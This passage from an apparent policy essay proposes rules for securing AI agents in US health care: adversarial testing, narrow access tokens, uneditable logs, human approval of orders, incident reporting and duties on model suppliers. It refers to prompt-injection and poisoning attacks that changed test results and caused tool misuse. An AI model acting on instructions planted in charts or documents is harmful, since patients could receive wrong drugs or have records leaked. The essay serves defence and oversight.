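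The comparison with doctors is weaker for attacks. A lie that fools one doctor may well fail with the next, but a text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool copies in other hospitals. A supplier can also replace the model behind a licensed agent between one patient and the next, whereas a doctor does not change that suddenly.

Utah's pilot for AI prescription renewals already resembles a probationary licence. It starts with physician review, and Doctronic says its software can renew only listed drugs, at an unchanged dose. If ordinary program code enforces these limits, they should hold whatever a patient types.

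The review period provides weaker protection. Suppose physicians checked 250 renewals and found no serious error. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, since 0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. More importantly, nearly all of those patients would have been honest, so the review would barely test how the software handles a dishonest one. Utah could test this by having testers submit false histories and forged records during the review period, while a physician still checks every renewal.

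### Adversarial testing before release

Six requirements could address the weaknesses described so far. FDA has not proposed a rule that includes any of them, although its discussion paper touches on several.

The first requirement would be that a company has outsiders attack its finished agent before patients or staff use it. The testers would know the agent's defences and revise their attacks based on how it responded. For each scenario, the company would report how often the testers succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts and how much harm each success could have done.

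Nasr and colleagues' results are strong evidence for using adaptive attackers in security tests, and the system cards show why the number of attempts matters. However, no one has shown that making such tests compulsory reduces harm to patients.

A regulator could inspect the full record of attempts and have an independent laboratory repeat some of them. FDA is already considering a suitable rule for its benchmarks, which would require those who judge answers to be independent of the product's maker and the model's developer. A separate set of secret scenarios would make it harder to train an agent specifically for the test.

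Convincing results require many scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios, a company must test 299 randomly chosen scenarios without a single successful attack, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If each scenario took a tester four hours, the smaller test would take about 1,200 hours, or seven months for one person. A large EHR vendor could easily afford that, but a start-up might not, especially if it had to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model.

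Part of this work should already be under way for medical devices. According to HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, FDA recommends that applications include AI-specific threat models and fuzz testing, which feeds software large amounts of odd or malformed input.

The result depends on the testers' skill, so a company could pass by hiring weak ones. Setting a minimum budget and level of access for the testers would help. Even then, a pass would only mean that the testers had failed to compromise the agent with a certain amount of effort, and buyers should not treat it as proof that the agent is secure.

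### Limits on permissions

A regulator could require an agent to start with no access. The company would list each tool and type of data the agent needs and explain why. The record system would then enforce the list, for example with access tokens that each cover one patient and one task.

Kearns's experiment supports a rule restricting an agent's access to data and tools. Tool misuse disappeared after he restricted both and made other changes. But most attacks that changed a Covid-19 result through the clinical fields still worked, so such a rule would not stop every attack.

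Compliance with this requirement would be easier to check than compliance with any of the others. An inspector can use the agent's token to request another patient's chart and see whether the record system refuses. The result should be the same every time, and the inspector does not need to understand the model or make it misbehave.

Kearns's redesign added little to the cost per report for most models. The larger expense would probably be upgrading record systems that cannot yet issue such narrow tokens. FDA cannot easily require a hospital or EHR vendor to upgrade for a scheduling agent, because the agent is not a medical device. ONC is better placed to require the upgrade because it could make narrow tokens a condition of the certification that nearly all hospital record systems already have.

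Clinicians may object that a fixed list of permitted records will not suit every patient. An agent that can open only the cardiology notes, for example, will miss the psychiatric drug that explains an abnormal heart rhythm. A rule could let a named member of staff widen an agent's access for one task, provided that the change is logged and the agent cannot make it itself.

### Agent identity and logs

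Third, regulators could require every agent to have its own account and every action to be labeled with the name of the person the agent was acting for. The hospital would keep a log that the agent could not edit, showing what the agent read and did.

The evidence for this comes more from demonstrations, such as the Doctronic test, ShadowLeak and the impersonation by display name, than from controlled experiments. No study seems to have measured how much faster hospitals would detect an attack with better logs.

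An inspector could test a hospital's logs by planting a harmless, marked instruction in a test patient's chart. Once the agent acted on it, the hospital would have a day to identify the document that contained the instruction, and would fail if nobody could search its logs.

Storing a full copy of what an agent reads costs little. If an agent reads about 200 kilobytes of text per task and performs 10,000 tasks a day, the copy takes up 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Paying staff to read the logs and investigate would cost far more.

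Keeping full copies of patient charts in the log would give thieves a second target. The hospital could reduce this risk by logging only a reference to each internal document and a short digital fingerprint, which would no longer match the document if anyone edited it. The log still needs full copies of outside web pages, since their owners can change or delete them.

The regulator would also have to decide how long hospitals must keep the logs. The EU will require at least six months for high-risk systems, but Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning often takes 6 to 12 months to detect. Their estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a hospital that kept logs for only six months could delete the evidence before detecting the poisoning.

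### Human approval for set actions

Regulators could list actions that an agent may prepare but not complete, such as ordering a new drug, deleting an allergy or sending a chart to a new recipient. Element A.1 in FDA's paper is related, but it would only test whether an agent stops for a person. ExecutiveGov reports that members of the US House want a similar limit in health insurance, which would bar AI from denying claims for lack of medical necessity.

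Requiring a doctor to review an agent's orders is a popular idea with limited evidence behind it. A doctor would catch some planted orders, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Hospitals could test whether doctors check orders before approving them by putting a few fake orders into the approval queue and counting how many are approved. The software would cancel any fake order that a doctor approved. A regulator could ask for the results and require a hospital to shorten the queue if doctors approved too many fake orders. Without such a test, an inspector could confirm that someone had approved each order but not whether they had checked it.

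The main burden is doctors' time. If an agent proposes 40 new drugs a day across a large practice and each takes two minutes to check, doctors spend a total of an hour and 20 minutes a day checking them. They would have done some of this work anyway.

Provider groups would have good reason to worry about this requirement. A company could argue that the doctor who approved the order is responsible for it, even if the company's software showed the doctor a confident summary instead of the forged letter. A fair rule would require the company to show the doctor the source of each proposed change, and would not shift all the liability to the doctor for approving it.

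### Incident reporting

Fifth, regulators could require hospitals, vendors and AI developers to report confirmed attacks on agents, and unauthorised actions by agents, to a central body within a fixed time. The requirement would cover cases in which nobody was harmed, because learning of a failed theft at one hospital can alert others to the threat.

OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government about the Medicare portal is a reason to set a legal deadline for such notices. But a deadline does not guarantee prompt reports, as Services Australia's record of reporting its own data breaches shows.

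Compliance is hard to check because a regulator does not know about the incidents it has not heard of. It can estimate their number if vendors and hospitals report separately. Suppose vendors report 40 incidents in a year, hospitals report 30, and 12 of these are the same. Vendors then knew about 12 of the hospitals' 30, or 40%. If they knew about the same share of all incidents, there were about 100:

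40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The true number would probably be higher, because obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists and well-hidden ones on neither.

The definition of an incident largely determines how much work a reporting requirement creates. In the earlier example, a hospital group's detector produced about 200 false alarms a day. If every alarm counted as an incident, that group alone would report about 73,000 false alarms a year. Requiring reports only for confirmed incidents would avoid this, but it would also give organisations a reason not to investigate alarms.

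Industry groups object to duplicate duties. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, the trade association AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" and that prescriptive new requirements could harm patient safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. That argument is partly persuasive for device makers, who already have to report serious injuries to FDA, but it doesn't apply to a scheduling agent, whose vendor has no such duty. Companies may also fear that attackers would learn from published reports which methods work. The central body could share technical details in confidence first and publish them once customers have had time to respond.

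### Duties on model suppliers

The last requirement would apply to companies whose foundation models other products depend on. They would have to announce model changes in advance, keep the previous version available for a time, and share the results of prompt injection tests that involve tools and outside documents. They would also have to describe how they screen training data for poisoning. FDA's voluntary files cover part of this, and a regulator could make them compulsory.

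Hospitals cannot do this work themselves. Their choice of supplier matters, as the wide range of results in Gray Swan's first competition showed.

Device makers could check for themselves whether suppliers meet one of these duties, giving notice of model changes. Innolitics suggests running the same tests on a product every night to detect unannounced changes. Claims about training data are much harder to verify, and a regulator would probably have to rely on documents and occasional audits.

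A few large suppliers could spread the cost over many customers. However, health care may be a small part of their business, and some might forbid medical use of their models rather than accept the duties. That could leave hospitals with fewer models to choose from or push them towards free models that no supplier takes responsibility for.

A duty to keep old model versions available protects hospitals from sudden changes in a product they have tested, but it can also weaken security because newer models may resist attacks better. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8. Limiting the duty to several months would give customers time to test the new version without letting them postpone the change indefinitely.

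This requirement faces a larger legal obstacle than the other five. FDA says that it regulates medical devices, not generative AI itself, and a general-purpose model is not a device just because somebody could use it in one. Without a new law, FDA would have to act through the device maker, for example by asking for proof that its model supplier has promised to announce changes. A start-up may have little power to get that promise from a much larger company. But if FDA expected it from every applicant, suppliers that wanted medical customers would have a reason to offer it as standard.
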